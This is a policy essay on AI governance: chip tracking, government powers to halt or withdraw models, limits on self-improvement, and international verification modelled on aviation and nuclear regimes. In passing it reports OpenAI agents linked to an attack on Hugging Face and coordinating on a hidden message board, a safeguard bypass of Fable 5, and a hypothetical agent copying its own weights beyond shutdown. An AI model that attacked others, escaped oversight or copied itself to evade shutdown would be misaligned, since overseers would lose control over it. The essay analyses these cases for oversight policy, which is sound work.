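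Foreign customers may see an American tracking system as surveillance by Washington. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its products contained any. A year later Beijing condemned the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Other governments have similar but milder worries. They might accept checks more readily if the checks ran on servers in several countries, used published software and gave no one secret access. Nvidia's tool does not meet these conditions, because it is partly meant to help the American government audit where chips have gone.

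Baker and colleagues warn that verification needs safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power. A government that knew the location and work of every large cluster could steal industrial secrets or watch a political opponent's data centre. Splitting the information among separate bodies and requiring a court order for anything beyond the routine count would reduce that risk. The risk is also a reason to start with the least intrusive measures. Registers, location checks and declarations need little access to anyone's work, and they would reveal most large clusters built with legally bought chips. Workload monitoring can wait until engineers have shown that it can expose cheating while protecting secrets, unless a government has reason to believe that a particular developer is hiding a training run.

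## The power to slow, halt or withdraw a model

An inspector who discovers a hidden training run, or an evaluator who finds a dangerous ability, can prevent harm only if someone has the power to act on the finding. Public debate about "pausing" or "shutting down" AI conflates five acts. Pausing development means that one company, or the whole industry, temporarily stops building more capable models. Stopping a training run ends a single computation. Ending internal use means that the developer's own staff and agents can no longer use a finished model. Withdrawing a public service ends customers' access to the model, and recalling weights means retrieving or destroying every copy of it.

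| Act | Who can do it today | By what means | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause development | The developer; no American or European official under a law written for the purpose | A management decision | Days for one company; no procedure for an industry |
| Stop a training run | The developer or the data centre's owner; a court | Ending the job or cutting off the chips; an injunction | Minutes for the developer; days or more for a court |
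| End internal use | The developer; the US government, for foreign staff | Revoking access and locking away the weights; export controls | Nine days in OpenAI's July case |
| Withdraw a public service | The developer; the US Commerce Department; the European Commission, within the EU | Switching off access; export controls; the AI Act | Hours in June 2026; probably months for the Commission |
| Recall weights | The developer, for copies that it or its contractors hold; nobody, for published copies | Deletion; takedown requests | Never complete after publication |

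### Halts inside a company

A developer can stop a training run within minutes, because the run is a set of jobs on computers the developer owns or rents. Developers save copies of the model during training, so they lose little work by stopping and can resume later. Stopping a run is therefore the easiest of the five acts, yet no authority has a quick way to order it. The EU's AI Act applies to models on the market, and American export controls restrict who gets access to a technology. A court could issue an injunction, but whoever asked for one would have to know about the run and persuade a judge that it was dangerous.

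Internal use is harder to end because staff and agents may be running several versions of a model in different places. After linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI took three days to shut down the research model's family and six more to find a version it had missed.

The companies that signed in Paris promised shutdown mechanisms that also work during training and internal use. The text published by the Government of the Netherlands gives "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples, so a developer could arguably keep the promise with restrictions alone. The companies did not say how quickly the mechanisms must work, nor did they agree to rehearse using them. The promise covers only what is "within their control", so if an agent copied its own model to a stranger's server, the companies would have no duty to be able to stop that copy, even though this is when people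 would most want a shutdown to work.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The best test so far of withdrawing a public service came in June, when the US Commerce Department demanded export licences for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June and did not explain the security concern in any detail. By 12:25 the next morning, Kahn (2026) was reporting in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that both models were off. Anthropic had taken about seven hours at most to withdraw a product that, by its own account, had hundreds of millions of users.

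Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered only foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. If it could have, a model that officials thought dangerous would have stayed available to any American who wanted to misuse it. Export control law governs who receives a technology, and it is a poor substitute for a law on whether the technology is safe.

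Lawyers also disagree about whether export law extends this far. According to Just Security, the basis was probably a 2018 statute that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company it needs a licence, as the department has often done for chips bound for China. An essay for the Harvard Law Review raises the problem that the letter named the models themselves, while customers of an online service receive only the models' answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the authority plausible but the facts unclear.

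Anthropic disputed the facts. The company found that the trick for getting round Fable 5's safeguards had turned up only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any trick. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases, because no developer can make its safeguards perfect. The warning is self-interested but probably correct. Anthropic did say that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it uses a transparent process set out in statute.

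The department lifted the controls after Anthropic accepted conditions, including proactive work on security, according to a letter DW described. The case may not be unique. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and compares its unpublicised reviews to a secret regulatory regime. If that is right, the American government can already halt releases but has no public standard for doing so.

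### The European Commission's power

The European Union has something closer to the process Anthropic asked for. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that the developer of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. It may first open a "structured dialogue", and if the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case.

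The Act defines withdrawal of an AI system as preventing further supply, and recall as aiming to get the system back, take it out of service or disable it. These definitions presumably also apply to models.

The Commission's enforcement powers began in August. It has probably not yet ordered the withdrawal of a leading model, as such an order would have been widely reported. Article 93 sets no timetable, and an evaluation followed by a dialogue would be far slower than the American letter. The power also covers only the European market, so a developer could comply by ending its European service while still selling the model elsewhere and using it internally.

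### Weights that anyone can download

None of these powers can retrieve a model once its weights are public. In 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly, and Meta's takedown requests did not stop them from spreading. Authorities can still act against websites that host a dangerous model, cloud companies that run it and firms that build products on it. That would end most lawful commercial use, but it would not stop a criminal from running a copy on a private machine.

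The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, led the open-weight models on one widely used index in early December. This gap determines how much anyone gains by withdrawing a closed model. If an open-weight model with the same ability appears six months later, the withdrawal has given people those six months to repair software or prepare hospitals.

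Moonshot tried to reduce the danger before release by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026). The share of tasks the model failed doubled, but it was still far more capable of hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%. This is probably because much of that skill comes from general programming ability. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further on the missing material, at a small fraction of the cost of building it.

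Moonshot's timing may be the more useful precedent. It released the model on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, so for twelve days it could still have withdrawn the model if users had found something alarming. A regulator could require a longer interval for the most capable models, during which outside testers would try to strip the safeguards. The delay would be a real drawback for defenders, since Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model to investigate the July attack. But nobody can undo a mistaken publication, and defenders would still get the weights if the tests went well.

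### Limits on recursive self-improvement

Other proposals would halt a kind of research instead of a particular model. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September that advanced AI could pose an existential risk, according to Reuters' *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). He asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on international red lines, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Brakel writes that Türk also demanded an immediate limit on recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe, a demand the Future of Life Institute shares.

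Anthropic had raised the subject on 4 June. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that no AI system has developed its successor without any human help, and that such a development is not inevitable. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports doubts that it is close. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the statement, puts the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Intelligence explosion* (2026).

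A limit would have to define what companies may not do, which is difficult because AI already does much of their work. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. Banning all use of AI in AI research would bring the company close to a standstill, while banning only full autonomy would change nothing yet. A practical rule would have to fall somewhere between these:

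- **Human decisions.** The rule could require a person to choose each line of research and approve each large training run. Approvals leave records that an inspector can read, though they can become automatic.
- **Compute.** The rule could cap the computing power that agents use for experiments nobody has reviewed. Companies can count this from their own logs. An outside monitor watching the chips could not, because an agent designing the next model looks much like one building a website.
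- **Pace.** The rule could limit how fast AI may speed up research. This comes closest to what people fear, but companies measure it badly. Anthropic's typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company calls almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was a fourfold gain in output, and Anthropic thinks that is too high as well.

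Human decisions and compute are therefore the better basis for a first rule, as long as inspectors can see internal logs and talk to staff in private.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, made a simpler proposal in a post quoted by Willison (2026). The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else would have access to it. The frontier would still advance, although Howard argues that it would by definition stand still. The company in second place could use the top-ranked model to overtake the leader, and the ban would then pass to the new leader while the others carried on. The proposal would spread power more evenly, which is what Howard wants, since he opposes slowing self-improvement at all.

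A limit on using AI agents for AI research could also slow the safety research meant to make the limit unnecessary. In April, Anthropic published an experiment on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a central problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Even so, a rule that kept agents out of AI research would prevent them from doing work like this. Because better methods for supervising models often also improve training, an exemption for safety research would be easy to abuse.

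One reason to set limits early, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, is that self-modifying systems could become so hard to understand that people can no longer monitor them. Its claim that development time would shrink from months to "literally seconds" is much less convincing. A model that designs its successor still has to train it, and with today's methods, training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips running for months. Anthropic expects that the supply of compute would then set the pace of development.

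### Company leaders' calls for a slower pace

Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It says a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Türk's demand, as Brakel reports it, includes a start date and an end condition but doesn't specify who would decide when the research is good enough.

ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) points out that by September both Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had called for slower development and for talks between the United States and China, while their companies kept advancing their own technology. Early that month, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk. It decided to release the model widely but at first reserve the strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers, according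 to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Limiting access is a safeguard, but it does not slow development.

The two men may be sincere. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would mostly change who leads, so a chief executive can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. If every company felt this way, each would only need to see that the others had stopped. But Anthropic also writes that the incentive to cheat is "enormous", because whoever continues in secret could take the lead. In that case, someone must also be able to punish a company that breaks the agreement.

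American competition law makes such an agreement risky. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

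The suit looks weak on its facts. Since 2007 the US Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege more than similar behaviour by competitors, and here the companies kept developing new models. An actual agreement to pause would be much riskier legally. In 1978, when an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding as a protection for public safety, the Court held that such a defence cannot justify suppressing competition. Any company may still slow down alone, and companies that obey a statute ordering all of them to pause are not conspiring. Antitrust law therefore mainly threatens the voluntary, joint pause that Anthropic considers useful. Most antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which safety information companies may share,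 but it would not protect an agreement to pause.

### The request to pause cryptography research

Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US National Security Agency (NSA) that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute, according to VandeHei. The administration asked them to pause, though VandeHei says it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the agency is considering tighter restrictions.

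On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies see no immediate threat and have consulted the government on what to disclose and when. In their joint statement, the companies add that they have restricted access to the findings and are building safeguards against misuse of their models, but they did not announce a pause.

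The request makes more sense than most proposals for a halt, because it covers one line of research and could end once engineers have installed replacement encryption, which already exists and is not affected by these weaknesses. Some intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the work. But an informal request does not bind companies that were never asked, and the public cannot tell whether those that were asked complied. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If another country's researchers are close behind, a pause in America also delays the warning that would persuade banks and governments to upgrade.

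### The case against halting

Halting a model, like licensing it slowly, deprives people of whatever it would have done for them. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a preview of Mythos found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Withdrawing such a model takes a tool away from defenders. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 first to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" while the public waited. Restoring access this way is a good answer to part of the objection, because a regulator can keep the most valuable uses going while it investigates, but it doesn't help customers who have built a business on the model and suddenly lose access.

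Opponents also argue that rivals will continue. Anthropic accepts that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only lets the least cautious developers catch up. The AI critic Gary Marcus, whom Kahn cites, expected the June order to persuade many Chinese-born researchers to leave American companies for China. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause, whose signatories included Musk and Yoshua Bengio. It went unheeded, as the Future of Life Institute's *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026) notes, and Musk launched his own AI company that year. Campaigners have since concluded that companies won't stop unless states make them. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe Team Human, a new movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

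The objection that rivals would gain ground is strong against a long pause by one company or country. It is much weaker against stopping a particular run or taking a misbehaving model out of internal use, because the developer keeps its staff, chips and weights, and may lose only days. A developer that is months ahead would still be in the lead after a delay that short.

Another objection is that if companies stop training but keep buying chips and improving their algorithms, the first models after a pause could be far more capable than anything people have learned to manage. A pause would therefore also have to limit how much computing power companies accumulate, or end in stages, with a test after each increase in scale.

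These consequences should determine how much evidence an authority needs before it acts. It can stop a training run on reasonable suspicion, because the developer can restart it the next day. It should have stronger evidence before it cuts off a service that millions of people depend on, though even that is reversible, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July. Before a developer publishes a model's weights, it should have to show that the model is safe in anyone's hands.

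## An international institution and the verification of compliance

The objection that rivals will carry on is much weaker if each country can check that the others have stopped. National regulators cannot arrange this alone, because their inspectors have no right to enter data centres in other countries. The leaders who signed the Call therefore asked UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. These jobs need different powers, and a government could accept one and refuse the others.

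Some researchers want a much stronger body than the leaders' institution, which could only help to uncover a violation and then call a meeting about it. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk based on research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, outlines a treaty under which an international body would enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict research. Possible penalties include sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure.

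### Setting standards, as in civil aviation

The nearest model for standards is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states that works under a 1944 treaty. Experts draft a standard, ICAO's governing council adopts it by a two-thirds vote, and it takes effect unless a majority of member states object. A government that cannot or will not comply must tell ICAO how its rules differ. ICAO can therefore adopt a standard without unanimous consent, though it has no power to make governments follow it.

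ICAO cannot ground aircraft, but governments follow most of its standards because they want their airlines to fly abroad. A state has to recognise another state's certificates for aircraft and crew only if the other state's requirements meet ICAO's minimum. ICAO also audits how well each government supervises its airlines and publishes serious failures. After it published one about Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States downgraded its own rating of Thai oversight and did not restore it until 2025.

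An international AI body would need technical staff, a voting rule and extensive information from developers, including results they would rather keep private. It could begin with areas where regulators already know what good practice looks like: the security of model weights, the logs a developer must keep and the time staff have to stop an agent after an alarm. Capability thresholds would be harder to agree on because evaluators still dispute how to measure capabilities.

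An AI institution modeled on ICAO would depend on national regulators. ICAO's auditors examine governments, and assume that each one has a regulator with the power to supervise airlines. The United States has no equivalent regulator for frontier AI, and the White House accord is voluntary. Supporters of common standards would first have to persuade the US government to create a regulator.

### From the Baruch Plan to nuclear inspection

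Most people cite nuclear weapons as the example for verification. In March 1946, an American government committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspection alone would not stop a country from making bombs in secret. Much of the work needed to build a reactor is also needed to build a bomb, so an inspector would be trying to judge intentions. The committee proposed that an international authority instead own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself.

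Bernard Baruch, the American envoy, took a version of this plan to the UN in June. He added a provision that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not surrender its veto.

Both sides had reason for suspicion. Under the plan, the Americans would keep their bombs and knowledge while foreigners surveyed Soviet mines, and Soviet scientists were already working on their own bomb. In December a UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

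The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, was far more modest. President Dwight Eisenhower had proposed it in 1953 as a way to share peaceful nuclear technology. The agency would help countries use nuclear energy and check that they did not divert nuclear material to weapons, though at first it checked only the projects that governments placed under its supervision.

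The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, extended inspection to all its members without nuclear weapons. These states promised never to acquire such weapons and to put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear-armed members to negotiate disarmament. The treaty let five states keep their weapons, and the IAEA inspects only the civilian plants that those states volunteer.

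Safeguards are a form of bookkeeping. For each plant and each period, inspectors calculate the "material unaccounted for" (MUF):

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock that inspectors find at the end. Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg. Its books should show 320 kg, so if the inspectors measure 318 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a first bomb, and tries to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month, because a cheat might need only weeks to make a weapon from it.

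Measurement error limits the method. In a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1% is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also seal containers, install cameras and arrive at short notice.

Checks on declared nuclear material do not find material that a state never declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site the IAEA had been visiting for years. Many states have since accepted an additional agreement, drawn up in 1997, that lets inspectors visit more places and take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work.

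### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it breaks

An AI inspectorate could account for chips in much the same way as nuclear material, but not for weights.

| | Plutonium and enriched uranium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount that matters | 8 kg of plutonium | Tens of thousands for a frontier training run | One copy |
| Ease of hiding | Radioactive; leaves traces | A large cluster fills buildings and draws tens of megawatts | A model with a trillion parameters takes about 2 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive |
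| What a theft leaves behind | A gap in the stock | A gap in the stock | The original, unchanged |
| Signs of military use | Uranium for power reactors is usually 3–5% uranium-235, for bombs about 90% | Hardly any | Hardly any |

An accounting formula like the one used for plutonium cannot reveal a stolen model, because the thief makes a copy and leaves the original in place. An inspectorate would have to prevent the theft or control the large computing clusters needed to run many copies at once.

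Civilian and military uses are harder to tell apart in AI than they were in atomic energy when Acheson and Lilienthal considered its control. An inspector who finds uranium enriched to 90% has strong evidence of a weapons programme. A model that finds flaws in software is useful both to the people who repair them and to an army that wants to exploit them, and an inspector cannot tell from the weights which use is intended. Inspectors could more realistically enforce a rule about how anyone trains, tests and guards a powerful model, whatever its purpose. Defence ministries would have to accept that rule too, which few would do willingly.

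The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also a poor precedent because its inspectors mainly check states that have no nuclear weapons, while an AI agreement would have to bind the two countries that lead in AI. A better precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union abolished their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah, and they checked what came out of the gates. The inspections continued until 2001, although neither side trusted the other. Missiles are much easier to recognise at a gate than model weights, but the treaty shows that rival powers sometimes let each other's inspectors in.

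### What on-site inspectors could check

An inspector at an AI company could count the chips, compare their serial numbers with a register and look for undeclared machines. She could also compare the hash of the model that customers use with the hash of the one evaluators tested. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so matching hashes show that the company has not swapped the model. Because they cannot rule out a copy elsewhere, she would also want to see who can export the weights and who has done so.

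An inspector's most valuable checks would be on the conduct of the company's staff. She could find out whether the company monitors its internal tests as closely as its products, trace a past alarm through the records, time a shutdown drill and talk to engineers in private. An inspector who read OpenAI's alerts in late June could have learned of the agents' message board before the break-in at Hugging Face. But this would have been useful only if she had been allowed to tell someone outside the company.

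Engineers have not yet built chips that can prove what they computed, but a government can provide some of the assurance such chips would give by letting inspectors visit its data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, makes deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still concludes that states could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years of serious effort. One of its schemes would require installing new hardware, designed only for verification, in the data centres.

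Inspectors could not certify that a model is safe, and they would struggle to tell a forbidden experiment from ordinary work. Inspectors under the proposed treaty to stop superintelligence would also struggle to make that distinction.

In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. The evaluators, who would be close to resident inspectors, would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

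Banking also offers a warning that monitoring a company may not be enough without the authority to regulate it. After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put staff inside Lehman Brothers. The staff gathered information about Lehman's finances for months, but the Fed was not its regulator, and Lehman failed in September.

Amodei is vaguer about international oversight. He wants democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. His evaluators would come from organisations such as METR, which would do little to reassure the Chinese government. He suggested a more specific starting point to the UN Security Council, narrow agreements that would include a ban on AI bioweapons, according to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a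 ban on AI bioweapons* (Stanciuc, 2026).

A ban on AI-made bioweapons is a sensible place to start, since the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids biological weapons and no government openly wants them. But the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a vast secret programme, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, partly to protect its drug companies' secrets. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, Associated Press, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked governments to work out how to verify what models can do. Without that verification, the ban would have the same main fault as the convention.

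Sam Altman of OpenAI has changed his mind about the form an international institution should take, or at least about its emphasis. In February he proposed a body similar to the IAEA, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). By July he wanted "a US-led international forum" that would set standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

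In the week of the Call, OpenAI again proposed American leadership, in the form of a global coalition on AI safety (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). The proposed standards would cover self-improving AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). Two days after the Call, Altman told the Security Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI." He also said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable and asked for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). The offer of technology in exchange for obedience is close to Eisenhower's, but it would be hard to recruit one competitor to a forum that the other leads.

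### Convening states when a model crosses a threshold

An international institution would need little power to call a meeting, but it would have to know when to call one. At present the developer is usually the first to learn that its model may have crossed a threshold, and often decides for itself whether it has. When outsiders disagree with the company, as they have over Anthropic's thresholds for automated research, diplomats could spend months arguing about whether a meeting was needed. The institution would need a right to see evaluation results and a named group of experts to rule on them. The World Health Organization has a workable version of this. Its director-general can declare an international health emergency after hearing an expert committee, even if the country concerned objects.

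The Security Council comes closest to what the leaders describe. Nine of its fifteen members can put a subject on the agenda, and no permanent member can veto that vote. France convened the September meeting on AI while it held the presidency. But the Council can order action only if nine members vote for it and none of the five permanent members, who include the United States and China, vetoes it.

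Even a compulsory referral can be delayed. Under the IAEA's statute, its board must report a state's non-compliance to the Security Council. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a September statement to the board, describes how the board postponed such a report in June and September 2025 and passed up another opportunity in November, each time to give Iran a further chance. By June 2026, inspectors had gone almost a year without access to the nuclear material in question, as the UK government complained to the board. The delays had a diplomatic purpose, but a board dealing with a dangerous AI model might not be able to wait a year.

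The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to get round the veto in the Security Council by having UN sanctions return automatically 30 days after one of the parties reported a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the clause, and the sanctions returned on 28 September 2025. Russia and China dispute the result. *Non-proliferation*, the United Nations' transcript of a later Council meeting, records the British delegate defending the Council's right to hold the meeting.

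A treaty on AI could use the same mechanism, so that an agreed pause would begin automatically unless states voted to cancel it. Such a pause would be much harder to block than a new resolution, though a powerful state could still ignore it.

A conference of the treaty's members could do the convening instead, and it would not need permanent members. But such conferences often decide by consensus, which gives every state a veto. The five-yearly review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document in 2015 and 2022.

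### The UN's panel and dialogue, and China's organisation

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, but neither can do any of the three jobs. The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly assessment of the evidence, without prescribing policy. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

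On 21 September, the day the leaders launched the Call, the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face, as Aguirre recounts. The warning is harder to dismiss than one from a campaign group or a company with a product to sell, because the panel's scientists come from many countries. But the panel cannot demand data from developers, so it relies on what companies disclose and what other researchers find. Its remit also excludes military AI.

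The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners. The Assembly scheduled the first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. Participants can compare policies there but cannot adopt binding rules. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, describes the UN's mechanisms as platforms for cooperation and says that regulation stays with sovereign states (NBC News, *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, September 2025). Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told the Associated Press this September that the UN was not in the driver's seat but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet".

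China says it wants the UN to play a central role, but it has also proposed an organisation of its own. Premier Li Qiang announced the plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025 and offered the city as its seat. President Xi Jinping promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn, when it was still a proposal and China was seeking members. Chinese officials have presented it mainly as a way to share technology, align countries' rules and help developing states catch up, and have said much less about inspection.

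The organisation could still help with verification if it gave Chinese officials and engineers a place to agree on technical standards with foreigners. It could equally lead to competing standards. If some countries adopted standards from Shanghai and others adopted those of an American-led forum, a developer could choose the easier set and still claim to meet an international standard.

### A coalition without the United States and China

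The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". The Call's signatories may therefore have to begin without the United States, whose companies worry them most, and probably without China.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that could give such a group some leverage. An international organisation would certify countries, not companies, after checking that each country had laws that met a common standard and enforced them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell that country the chips or machines it needs. A developer there would lose its customers in every member state, which would give it a reason to lobby its government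 to join.

The signatories have more bargaining power than their small number of AI companies suggests. The president of the European Commission signed the Call, and the European Union has about 450 million inhabitants. The Netherlands and Germany also signed. The Dutch company ASML makes machines for manufacturing chips, and the German firm Zeiss supplies the mirrors for them.

There is also some evidence that exclusion works. The Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments that fights money laundering, has no founding treaty but publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. In a 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that being listed reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

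But the United States has belonged to that group from the start, and banks everywhere need access to dollars. A closer test came in 2012, when the EU began to charge foreign airlines for emissions on flights to and from Europe. China barred its airlines from taking part, and the US Congress passed a law that allowed the government to do the same. The EU suspended the charge for intercontinental flights within the year. Although it had a legal basis for the charge and a large market, it gave way because the two largest outsiders refused together. Washington could retaliate over AI as well, and ASML depends on American parts.

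Members would also hurt themselves by shutting out American and Chinese models. Their hospitals and software firms would lose the best tools, and defenders might be left with weaker models than their attackers. Everyone would know this, so the threat to exclude these models might not be believable. Tracing AI through a supply chain is also nearly impossible, now that models write much of the world's software.

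A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems. Members could limit the ban to sales of the models themselves, and exempt developers that meet certain conditions everywhere they operate, including in internal tests. OpenAI would then have to secure its test environments in California to sell its models in Europe. The bloc could start with the few conditions that an inspector can check, and a company could meet them even if its government had not joined. This is more practical than certifying whole countries, and it would probably improve the conduct of most of the leading American companies. It would not cover military laboratories, companies that never sell abroad or models whose weights are already public, and no market rule could be used to verify a pause between the United States and China.

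The coalition could also prepare for the day when the two powers want such a pause. Norway and the United Arab Emirates, both signatories, have attracted large AI data centres. Members could test inspections on one another there and publish the faults they found. France and China stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty for its first 22 years, then joined a system that others had built. But they kept their nuclear weapons when they joined, and an AI agreement that admitted the leaders in AI on similar terms would achieve little.

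Amodei prefers to begin with the democracies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the global step as American coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". A Chinese negotiator would reasonably ask what China gains by opening its data centres to a country that refuses to sell it chips. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that risks on the scale Amodei describes extend beyond such a coalition's borders. It calls on the UN to begin a process on verification before the next major leap in capability, and to draw on arms control between states that distrust each other.

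The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, advises the US government to use its new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, while countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity together. Either effort can begin without the other, and the joint technical work doesn't need permission from the United States or China.

### Countries that fear exclusion

Many governments worry less that AI will escape control than that others will control it and leave them out. In a September 2025 debate, members of the Security Council raised digital inequality and disagreed about whether to govern AI centrally or through national rules, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. The leaders who signed the Call also acknowledged the worry about being left out.

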